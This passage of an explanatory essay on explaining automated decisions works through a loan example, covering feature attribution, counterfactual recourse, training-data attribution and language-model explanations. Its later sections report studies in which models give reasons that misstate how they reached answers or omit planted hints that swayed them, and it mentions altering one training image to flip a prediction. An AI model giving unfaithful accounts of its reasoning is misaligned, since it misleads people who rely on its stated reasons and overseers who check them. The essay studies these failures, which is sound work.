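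An invented example with income as the only input shows why. An applicant earning $40,000 scores 44, and the reference applicant, earning $60,000, scores 54. Completeness forces income's share to be −10, however the score changes between those two incomes. The score might rise steadily by 5 points for each $10,000, or it might fall steadily to 39 at $50,000 and then climb to 54. A $5,000 raise would add 2.5 points under the first model and subtract 2.5 under the second, but the attribution is the same. In the full theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution and any local behaviour, a rich family of models contains one that has both.

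The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small neural networks trained on five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and with image classifiers trained on three sets of pictures. They changed one input at a time slightly and checked whether the attributions predicted how the model responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, perhaps because those models were simple, but on images every method did about as badly as guessing.

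There are exceptions. The gradient is reliable by definition for very small changes. If the user knows that the model is linear, an attribution can reveal its weights. For example, the applicant's −6 for an address held three years less than average means that each year is worth two points. Even then, a zero is ambiguous, because income's share, measured against the average applicant, would have been zero whatever its weight. A user can also skip attribution and query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten inputs and an output that changes no faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries would detect a meaningful response to a small change over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A lender could run that many queries in seconds or minutes on most credit models, but the applicant has no access to the model.

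*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated inputs, and that attribution to whole groups can succeed in those cases. In the version of the loan model with a joint penalty, a grouped explanation could report −28 for missed payments and address together, without splitting the penalty between them.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) considers more broadly what a user can learn from explanations of models that use tabular data. It starts with all the models that the user considers possible and that fit the decision she received. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how those models could treat other cases. For example, a user who knows that the model is linear can work out its entire formula from its score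 and slopes at one point. She learns nothing about other cases from the same information if she knows only that the model is a smooth function, because such a function could still take almost any value a short distance away.

By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees whose depth has a known limit, but not about trees of unlimited depth. No finite number of explanations makes an uninformative method informative. The result has some bearing on gradient boosting, the type of model the Bank of England found most common. Each of its small trees has limited depth, but their sum can be as complex as a very deep tree. The theorems do not establish how much a SHAP explanation reveals about such a model in practice.

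Günther and colleagues still accept these explanations as rules of thumb for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong inference does little harm, as in the newsgroup example. Their standard is strict because it counts only models that an explanation rules out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable. For decisions about people, they recommend that the provider also disclose how complex or stable the model is near the case. An applicant who knew that her score could only rise with income could rule out the model that dips at $50,000.

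### The smallest change that would have helped

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing up the score. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017 as a way to inform people about automated decisions without opening the model. In the version that Günther and colleagues give, the method searches for the smallest change *v* to the applicant's inputs *x* that reverses the decision:

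minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

If the search may change only one input, there are three possible answers for the loan applicant. She would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for ten years, earned $72,000, or missed no payments. Either of the first two changes would bring her score to exactly 60. Removing only one of the missed payments would not be enough.

Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance. With income in tens of thousands of dollars, the changes are 8 for time at the address, 3.2 for income and 2 for missed payments, so the change in missed payments is smallest. With income in hundreds of thousands, the income change shrinks to 0.32 and becomes the smallest. If the search can combine inputs, the smallest change in the original units is about $6,200 more income, three more months at the address and 1.24 fewer missed payments.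 Missed payments come in whole numbers, so a designer has to specify which changes are possible and how difficult each one is, because the formula doesn't contain that information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* acknowledges that researchers dispute whether any sensible measure of similarity exists.

The best choice also depends on what the applicant wants to do. Recourse, in that paper's terms, means changing a future decision, and contesting means overturning a past one. If she did miss the payments, that answer is useless for recourse, because she cannot now make them on time. If the lender's record is wrong, it is the most useful of the three answers, because it shows her which entries to check. Even so, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds counterfactuals, LIME and a related rule-based method of limited value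 to people who want to challenge a decision.

The person choosing the explanation may have other motives. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected customer to raise her income, stay longer in her job and borrow less, but hides that the model would have approved her if she were a man. They also note that an honest answer can reveal the bank's income threshold, which may be a trade secret.

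For a complex model, a counterfactual may hold only at a single point. Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are guaranteed to be the nearest cases with a different outcome, from weak ones, which have a different outcome but may not be the nearest. A strong one is always informative, because every case closer to the applicant's must have the same outcome as hers. But practical software uses search shortcuts that cannot guarantee the nearest case, so it produces weak ones. In a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, the decision can switch back when the inputs move slightly past the suggested values. An applicant told to earn $72,000 might be refused at $73,000. This cannot happen with the loan formula, because it never penalises extra income.

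### When the applicant follows the advice

Even with the loan formula, the applicant may be unable to change one input without changing another. Suppose she can earn $72,000 only by taking a job in another city. Moving resets her years at the address to zero, so her score is 40 + 36 − 20 + 0 = 56 and the lender refuses her again. After a move she would need $80,000. The ten-year answer, by contrast, overstates the time she needs if her pay rises by $1,000 a year while she waits. She then gains two and a half points a year and passes in less than six and a half years. The explanation described the formula correctly in both cases. Useful advice also requires a causal account of how her income, address and payments affect one another, which neither the formula nor the search provides.

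Martens and colleagues identify a related confusion between why the system denied someone credit and why that person is not creditworthy. The formula determines how changing an input affects the score, but not whether the change makes the person more likely to repay. A long stay at one address may predict repayment only because people with steady jobs tend to move less often. An applicant who turns down a better job to avoid losing points for moving would then improve her score and perhaps harm her finances.

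Retraining can also make an explanation out of date. If many applicants stay at one address to earn points, a long stay will predict repayment less well, and the lender may give it less weight when it refits the formula. Suppose the weight falls from two points a year to one and nothing else changes. The applicant who waited until her tenth year now scores 50 and would need twenty years at the address to qualify, even though the lender's explanation was correct when she received it. Waiting eight years for a loan is an extreme case, but any advice that takes time to follow carries the same risk unless the lender promises to honour it.

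*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The applicant could then ask about $72,000 and a new address together, and learn about the second refusal before she moved. Günther and colleagues' finding that more explanations do not help with complex models matters less here, because she would be asking about the case she plans to bring about rather than generalising from another. She would still need to predict the effects of her own plans, and the answer would still hold only until the lender refitted the formula.

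### Whether recourse gives people power

Supporters of counterfactuals defend them by pointing to what people can do with them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* sets out two moral arguments for recourse. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if the institutions around them are regular enough to understand and work with. Someone who knows how to get a refused loan approved can plan for the house or business that depends on it. Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien appeal to the capability approach, which evaluates arrangements by the real options people have. On their view, recourse must offer changes that are feasible and varied enough to suit people in different circumstances, so a single suggestion would often not be enough.

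Zeynep Pamuk, writing about governments in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that a correct counterfactual gives its recipient more power to get what she wants, but objects that it also gives others more power over her. Pamuk argues that the recipient learns what to change, but not the reasons for the decision or whether the procedure is reliable, so she can follow or ignore the advice but cannot examine it. Most methods also produce only a few of the many possible counterfactuals, which lets whoever designs the selection shape the recipient's choices. If the designers select what they think is best for her, they are being paternalistic. If they select by a technical measure or at random, they fail to consider her interests. And if she badly needs the outcome, she has little real freedom to ignore the advice.

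Pamuk illustrates this with child protection, where some American authorities use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. She imagines such a system listing what parents must do to keep their child, from attending appointments to giving up alcohol or moving house. Few parents would dare to refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them. Pamuk regards this as a form of social control that falls mainly on poor families.

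Pamuk recognises that social workers already make demands like these. She argues that automation makes matters worse because parents can question a social worker and plead their case, and because demands based on a model are less likely to make intuitive sense. She adds that people who comply make the algorithm more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. But compliance can also make a model less accurate. In the loan example, an applicant who stays put only for the points makes the address a worse predictor of repayment. Pamuk's claim is more plausible where the recommended change actually reduces the risk.

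How far the objection applies to a private lender depends partly on whether the applicant can go elsewhere. An applicant with several lenders to choose from can ignore one lender's views on where she should live, but if they all use similar scores, she is in much the same position as Pamuk's parents. A supporter of recourse can also reply that withholding the counterfactual would leave the lender just as powerful and the applicant less able to cope. This is a good argument against saying nothing, but a weaker one for offering only counterfactuals. Letting her test her own ideas would reduce the lender's control over which options she sees. Publishing the whole formula would reduce it further, since she could work out every combination that reaches 60.

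Neither measure would give her any say in whether the lender should reward people for staying at one address. Pamuk objects that counterfactuals make the individual responsible for the outcome and leave the terms of the decision unquestioned. She proposes instead that officials justify the whole system in public.

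## Explaining a decision by the training data

The loan formula rewards people for staying at one address because of something in the lender's records of past borrowers. Training data attribution is the search for the individual records responsible. Most methods score each training example by its contribution to an output, much as feature attribution scores each input.

### Resemblance, copying and influence

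A training example can resemble the case the model is deciding, or contain the same text as the model's output, without having changed that output. An example changed the output if the model would have given a different answer without it. People who see a list of "relevant" training examples may assume that those examples changed the output, but many lists show only resemblance or shared text.

The simplest method is to show similar past cases. A program measures the distance between the applicant's inputs and those of each past borrower, and displays the closest records. If the model decides by looking up the nearest cases, these records produced the decision. Otherwise they may have had no part in it. For example, the closest record could be one the lender set aside to test the model, in which case it had no effect on the model's weights.

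*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) found that the training examples that help a model classify an input correctly are not always the ones that resemble it. The paper compared two image classifiers that both correctly labelled a picture of a fish. In the simpler one, training pictures of fish that were close to the test picture mostly helped, and pictures of dogs mostly did harm. In the other, a neural network, some of the most helpful training pictures were of dogs that looked nothing like the fish. In a third model, which distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, one training picture of a 7 made the model less confident that another 7 was a 7.

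Text shared between a training document and a model's output is a poor sign that the document influenced the output. A language model that writes "Paris is the capital of France" would probably still write it if any one web page containing that sentence were removed from its training data, because thousands of other pages state the same fact. The model can also learn a fact from a page that shares no phrase with its output.

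Leave-one-out retraining directly tests a training example's influence by training the model again without it and comparing the outputs. This usually takes too much compute, since checking a million examples requires a million training runs, but anyone can do it by hand on a very small model.

### Ten past borrowers

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers and predicts default from length of tenancy alone. Ten of the borrowers had short tenancies, and four of those ten defaulted. Of the 990 with long tenancies, 99 defaulted. The model's prediction for an applicant is the share of defaulters in her group, which is 40% for a short tenancy and 10% for a long one. The refused applicant has been at her address for two years, which counts as short.

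| Records removed | New prediction | True change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defaulter | 33.3% | −6.7 points | −6 points |
| One borrower who repaid | 44.4% | +4.4 points | +4 points |
| Three defaulters | 14.3% | −25.7 points | −18 points |

The last column comes from the influence function, a shortcut that avoids retraining. The true changes show that the six people who repaid also influenced the prediction, by lowering it, so a lender that showed the applicant only the defaulters would give her a one-sided account. They also show that the effects of removing records one at a time do not sum to the effect of removing them together. Removing each of the three defaulters separately, and putting each back before removing the next, lowers the prediction by amounts that sum to 20 points. Removing all three together lowers it by 25.7 points, because each record has more influence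 when the others are gone.

Suppose those three defaulters all worked at one factory and lost their jobs when it closed. Without them, the gap between short and long tenancies shrinks from 30 points to about 4, so the lender's case for penalising short tenancies depends heavily on a single event. No attribution method could have found this from the model and its data, because the lender did not record anyone's employer. All four defaulters have the same score, including the one who never worked at the factory. To think of removing those three together, someone has to know or ask about the borrowers' circumstances.

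### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang adapted the influence function from a branch of statistics that dates from the 1970s. Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), where the loss L measures the model's error on one example. Koh and Liang give one example *z* a small extra weight ε and work out how far the minimum moves. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the new parameters θ′ satisfy

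∇R(θ′) + ε∇L(z, θ′) = 0

where ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to all the parameters. Let Δ be the change, θ′ − θ. If Δ is small, a straight line approximates each slope well, which gives

∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ)]Δ ≈ 0

Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R. It records how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. The first term is zero because θ was the old minimum, and the term that multiplies ε by Δ is negligible because both are small. What remains is HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ), so

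Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then move by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Multiplying by the slope of the loss on a test case gives the effect on that case:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The term ∇L(z, θ) measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters, and the pull is weak if the model already fits the example well. The Hessian measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. A single example can shift a parameter a long way if few other examples would fit worse as a result, but hardly at all if many would, because the loss then rises steeply.

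The loan model has two parameters, one prediction for each group. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a defaulter with a short tenancy has size 0.6, the gap between the outcome of 1 and the prediction of 0.4. The Hessian's entry for each group is that group's share of the borrowers, 0.01 for short tenancies and 0.99 for long ones. Removing the defaulter lowers the short-tenancy prediction by (1/1,000) × 0.6 / 0.01 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The gradient for a defaulter with a long tenancy is larger, at 0.9, but that group has 989 other borrowers, so removing the record lowers the long-tenancy prediction by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

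The estimate of 6 points is below the true 6.7 because the formula keeps the Hessian fixed, in effect dividing the pull by ten borrowers when only nine remain. The error is much larger with three removals, where the estimate is 18 points and the true figure is 25.7. Koh and Liang acknowledge that their method depends on the model not changing too much, and they leave open how to estimate the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital.

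### What the applicant, the bank and an auditor learn

Influence scores can help a developer trace a model's mistakes to its training data. In a hospital example from the same paper, Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left three returns among four children, and the model then made mistakes about many other children. The model's weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one child the model got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else.

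A bank can use the same scores to decide which records to check. Koh and Liang reversed the labels of a random tenth of the emails in a spam dataset and found that checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the largest errors. An auditor might also want to know how far a model depends on a few records, because a model that depends heavily on them is easy to tamper with. Koh and Liang could reverse a chosen prediction of the dog-and-fish classifier in 57% of their attempts by altering just one of the 1,800 training pictures, in a way that no viewer would notice.

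The refused applicant learns that her 40% default risk is based on ten people, three of whom lost their jobs in a factory closure that had nothing to do with her. She can now argue that the bank has little evidence about people who have recently moved, which is a stronger complaint than any she could base on the formula. But she has not shown that the correct figure is 14.3%, the rate among the other seven, because one more default among them would double it. The bank could also reply that factories do close, and that new arrivals in a town may be the first to lose their jobs. An auditor could settle part of this dispute by requiring the bank to collect more records, but those records would not settle whether a lender should penalise people for moving.

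### Influence functions in neural networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression can meet these conditions, so influence functions suit the traditional credit scoring models that use it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Gradient boosting, which is common in finance, builds its trees from yes-or-no splits, so the formula must be adapted for it.

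Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how much accuracy the method loses in neural networks. They compared influence scores with the results of retraining by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the training examples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On handwritten digits, for the test image that each network got most wrong, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Leaving out a standard penalty on large parameters during training also lowered the correlation, from 0.97 to about 0.51 for a tiny network that classified flowers.

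On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training pictures, Basu and colleagues got correlations below 0.15, but they doubted whether retraining was a reliable standard at that scale. When they trained the full model for a little longer without removing any pictures, the loss on one test picture fell by 0.679. A change of that size can hide the effect of removing one picture, and it is not clear that removing one in 1.2 million has a noticeable effect. They suggest removing groups of pictures instead.

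*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers a more favourable reading of the same failures. It splits the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts, three of which come from differences between the two procedures. Retraining starts from scratch, while the estimate starts from the finished model. The estimate also includes a term that keeps the parameters near their current values, and retraining continues any training that was incomplete. Only the other two parts are approximation errors, one from using a linear approximation and one from solving the equations inexactly. For most networks, these two were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

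Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than of the effect of retraining. The PBRF is roughly the result of reducing one example's weight while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions close to their current values. This may be all a developer needs to find mislabelled records. It is less suitable for an applicant who asks whether the bank would have refused her if it had never lent to those factory workers. Her question is about the model the bank would have built without their records, whereas the PBRF describes how engineers might remove their influence from the existing one.

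The PBRF also gave researchers a practical standard for checking influence estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used it to validate estimates for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. These estimates relied on an approximation to the Hessian called EK-FAC, and were the first from influence functions for language models of that size. The work covered only the initial training, before developers turn a model into an assistant, and the models were smaller than the assistant whose answers were studied, so it did not explain why a finished chatbot gave a particular answer.

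### Datamodels, TRAK and exact influence

Andrew Ilyas and others proposed another approach, called datamodels, in 2022. They train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output for one case, and fit a simple formula that predicts the output from the list of included examples. The formula's weights are the attribution scores, and they depend on the size of the subsets. In the loan example, swapping a defaulter for someone who repaid changes the prediction by 20 points if each model trains on five of the ten short-tenancy borrowers, but by 10 points if it trains on all ten.

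Datamodels need so many training runs that they are practical only for small models. TRAK, a method from 2023, replaces most of the retraining with gradients, which measure how each training example would change the model's parameters. It compresses the gradients by random projection and averages the results over a few trained models. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes other methods that apply Shapley values to training examples or track each example's effect through checkpoints saved during training.

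Researchers compare such methods using the linear datamodeling score. They remove random subsets of the training data, retrain, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) scores far higher than earlier methods. Prediction had been difficult partly because training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data differ. Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the random choices and ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data. They compute the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run.

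MAGIC's predictions for an image classifier correlated at 0.96 with the true results when a random 1% of the training data was removed, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. The correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset), where earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC is less accurate when as much as 20% of the data is removed, for the same reason that the loan estimate got worse with three removals. It also works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on the result, which sometimes requires changing the training procedure.

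Tracing a single prediction to the training data takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A lender that refused 10,000 people a month would need the equivalent of at least 30,000 training runs to explain that month's decisions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that reduce this by tracing mixtures of predictions. One backward pass can measure any weighted sum of many predictions' scores, so a limited number of well-chosen sums is enough to estimate the scores for each prediction. Both methods outperformed the available alternatives on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

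*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) works at a much larger scale, with models of up to 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples, but only approximates influence. It uses up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method, LoGRA, with at least the same quality. That quality may still be modest, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in several recent studies of language models, influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers deleted examples or changed their weight.

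### Tests on language models

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times isn't feasible, so benchmarks often test whether attribution is useful for some task. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts, and no method was best at all three. For the toxicity test, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On the largest model, LESS, a gradient-based attribution method, scored 0.63, where 1 is perfect. When they added examples in which an assistant refuses a toxic request, its score fell to 0.37. The score of WildGuard, a classifier that only reads the text, fell from 0.83 to 0.82.

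Jiao and colleagues infer that attribution methods are sensitive to style and confuse it with intent. But the refusals may have influenced how the model handled toxic requests. If so, a method that ranked them highly measured influence correctly, and its only error was to rate them as toxic. Retraining provides better evidence. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS rated most toxic and retrained the model, it became safer.

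Tracing facts to the training documents that support them raises a similar difficulty. BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, often outperformed attribution methods in earlier tests. Jiao and colleagues suspected this was because the correct documents used the same words as the question. When they replaced names in the documents, such as Microsoft with Google, BM25 found 31% of the supporting documents among its top 50 on the largest model, compared with 63% for the best gradient method. But comparing the model's internal representations, which measures only resemblance, also found 63%.

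Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark that varies one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents they wrote. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them, while EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the question's format reduced TRAK's success rate to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because each invented function had a distinctive name.

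The usual methods failed mostly because they average over every word in a document, while only a few words carry the fact. The standard loss makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor (1 − p), where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct word. For a fact the model has learned well, *p* is close to 1, so the words that taught the fact get almost no weight. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

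They also tested the change in the loss by retraining on an older benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, both changes together raised the drop from 30% to 46%. These figures are better evidence of influence than success at finding the documents that state a fact, because they measure how the model performs without the removed documents. However, they only measure the influence of groups of documents. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model would not know the fact without the group.

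### Matching the text

The training data of a full-size language model are too large for any of these methods. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for text that the model's output shares with the training data. It covers all the training data of the open OLMo models, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

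The system uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is much like finding a word in a dictionary. It first finds the longest passages of the model's answer that occur word for word in the data. It keeps the passages with the rarest wording, about 23 for an answer of typical length, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance using BM25 and highlights the matching passages. The search averages about 4.5 seconds. If a model writes that Seattle's Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a matching web page from the training data and judge whether the source is reliable.

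Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. A false statement can appear word for word in thousands of documents. The system can also miss the source of an answer if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the system on code with renamed variables. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, its ranking score was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's, because every new name breaks a match.

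### What non-experts make of training examples

Few studies have tested any of this on people without technical training, and most of those showed them similar cases rather than influential ones. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment by Cai and others with 1,150 users of an online drawing game, in which an AI system guessed what they had drawn. Users who saw similar drawings felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. The experiment recorded how people felt, and people can feel they understand a system when they don't.

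People may dislike having a loan decision explained by similar past cases. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) compared several styles of explanation for loan and insurance decisions. Participants who saw the styles side by side rated the process as less fair, and the factors as less appropriate, when the explanation pointed to a past case than when it described which changes would have altered the result. In the loan scenario, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. These ratings don't necessarily count against the explanation, because a person who learns that a bank judged her by what strangers did may understand the decision correctly and object to it for that reason.

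*AIDE* (2024) uses influential training examples, and selects them according to whether the prediction is correct, wrong or ambiguous. Its user study had 33 participants, only five of whom were beginners in machine learning. All five rated the explanations of correct and wrong predictions favourably, and four did so for ambiguous ones. Five people are too few to support any conclusion about bank customers, and their favourable ratings do not show that they could have used the examples to challenge a decision.

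### Data that nobody can show

All these methods need the training data, which people who want an explanation often cannot get. Sarkar points out that developers may withhold or destroy the data for reasons of privacy, security or intellectual property. OLMoTrace is possible only because OLMo's developers publish its training data. A bank that buys its model from another firm may never have seen the records used to train the model. Without the data, Sarkar adds, people may blame the model for errors that came from its examples, and cannot distinguish its original reasoning from text it merely repeated.

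Once a lender deletes a past borrower's record, nobody, including an auditor, can calculate its influence on a model that is still in use. Exact methods such as MAGIC are especially demanding because they must retrace the training run with the same examples in the same order. To answer questions about influence later, a lender must keep the data for as long as it uses the model, which may conflict with its duty to delete personal information.

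Even a lender that has every record may be unable to show them to the applicant, because they describe other people's debts. It could give her a summary instead, such as "three of the four defaulters lost their jobs when a factory closed", but she couldn't check it, and in a small town it might identify the defaulters.

Training data can also be too large for people to inspect. ImageNet contained hundreds of photographs of real people labelled with insults and slurs, and thousands of researchers built models on it for years before anyone studied the labels closely. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people working full time would need nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. OLMo's training text is roughly nine times as long.

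Attribution can reduce the reading by picking out the most influential examples, but only if some examples matter much more than others. Suppose the lender had 10,000 past borrowers with short tenancies, of whom 4,000 defaulted. The prediction would still be 40%, and removing one defaulter would lower it by only 0.006 percentage points, so no individual record would be worth showing to the applicant. The lender could truthfully tell her only that about 40% of past borrowers with short tenancies had defaulted, which it could find by counting, without attribution.

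## Explaining the decisions of language models

The loan formula takes three numbers and returns a score. Suppose the lender replaces it with a language model that reads the whole application, including a letter from the applicant, and returns a decision with a paragraph of reasons. The applicant can now explain that she missed two payments while in hospital, which the formula had no input for. She also gets reasons in ordinary English, and nobody has to run LIME or SHAP to produce them.

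Methods that explain a decision by its inputs work less well when the input is a letter. A program can divide the letter into words, sentences or facts, and each division gives different attributions. Deleting a sentence may change the letter's tone as well as its content, and there is no obvious average letter to use as background data. The model may also give different decisions for the same letter. Explaining the decision by the training data is no easier, since researchers can only approximate influence functions for large language models.

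The reasons a language model gives for a decision may not be what led to it. The model writes them as it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns learned mostly from human writing. People have written many refusals that mention debts and missed payments, so the model can write a convincing one whether or not those facts affected its decision.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

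*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a simple case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. When the researchers asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59, it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

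The Anthropic researchers had also traced the model's computation, and it looked quite different. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised table of one-digit sums in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5, without either process carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the trace on the conversation in which they had asked for an explanation, and found the same parts of the model active.

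Researchers attribute the mismatch between how the model adds and how it explains addition to the different ways it learned to do each. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to improve its predictions. Nothing in that process required its explanation to match the method it uses.

The schoolbook method did not produce the model's answer, but it justifies that answer better than an accurate account of the model's computation would. Anyone who follows the method can confirm that 95 is right, while the accurate account would leave a reader wondering how close the estimate of 92 was. This mismatch hardly matters for sums, because the reader can check the result. But an applicant who is told she was rejected because of her debts cannot check the decision this way. If her debts did not affect the decision,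 her appeal will address the wrong issue.

### Testing stated reasons with planted hints

The model in the addition example gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. These models process what they have already written before choosing each new word, so the chain of thought can influence the decision. This gives us more reason to think it is faithful than we have for an explanation written afterwards.

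To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with something added that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and others introduced this approach in 2023. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority, and found that models followed these cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer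 than reasoning that mentioned it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was 53.9% for hints that suggested the user's preferred answer and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

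These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and that on hints about the user's preference, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and comparing the 89.9% with the 25% from 2025 does not justify concluding that the problem is nearly solved. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) gives another reason for caution in its title. The models Young tested date from early 2026 at the latest, and none is a closed model of the kind that many businesses rent.

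Another of Young's results may matter more to people outside the lender. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it when they answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, and a keyword search doesn't distinguish admissions from passing mentions. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final letter is likely to see the less informative text.

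### Factors that never appear in the reasons

An experimenter who plants a hint knows which influence to look for, but in a real application nobody knows in advance which facts the model responds to. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic search for such facts, which was applied to seven language models making decisions about loans, job interviews and university places.

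The search begins with a language model that reads about thirty applications and suggests facts that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion or how formally she writes. For each fact, a program produces two versions of every application it tests, one that brings out the fact and one that removes or reverses it. The model under test decides on both. If the pairs with different decisions favour one version by a margin that chance would rarely produce, the fact influences the decision. If the model's written reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30% of those pairs, Arcuschin and colleagues call the influence an unverbalised bias. Dismissing the fact as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating it in a summary of the application does not.

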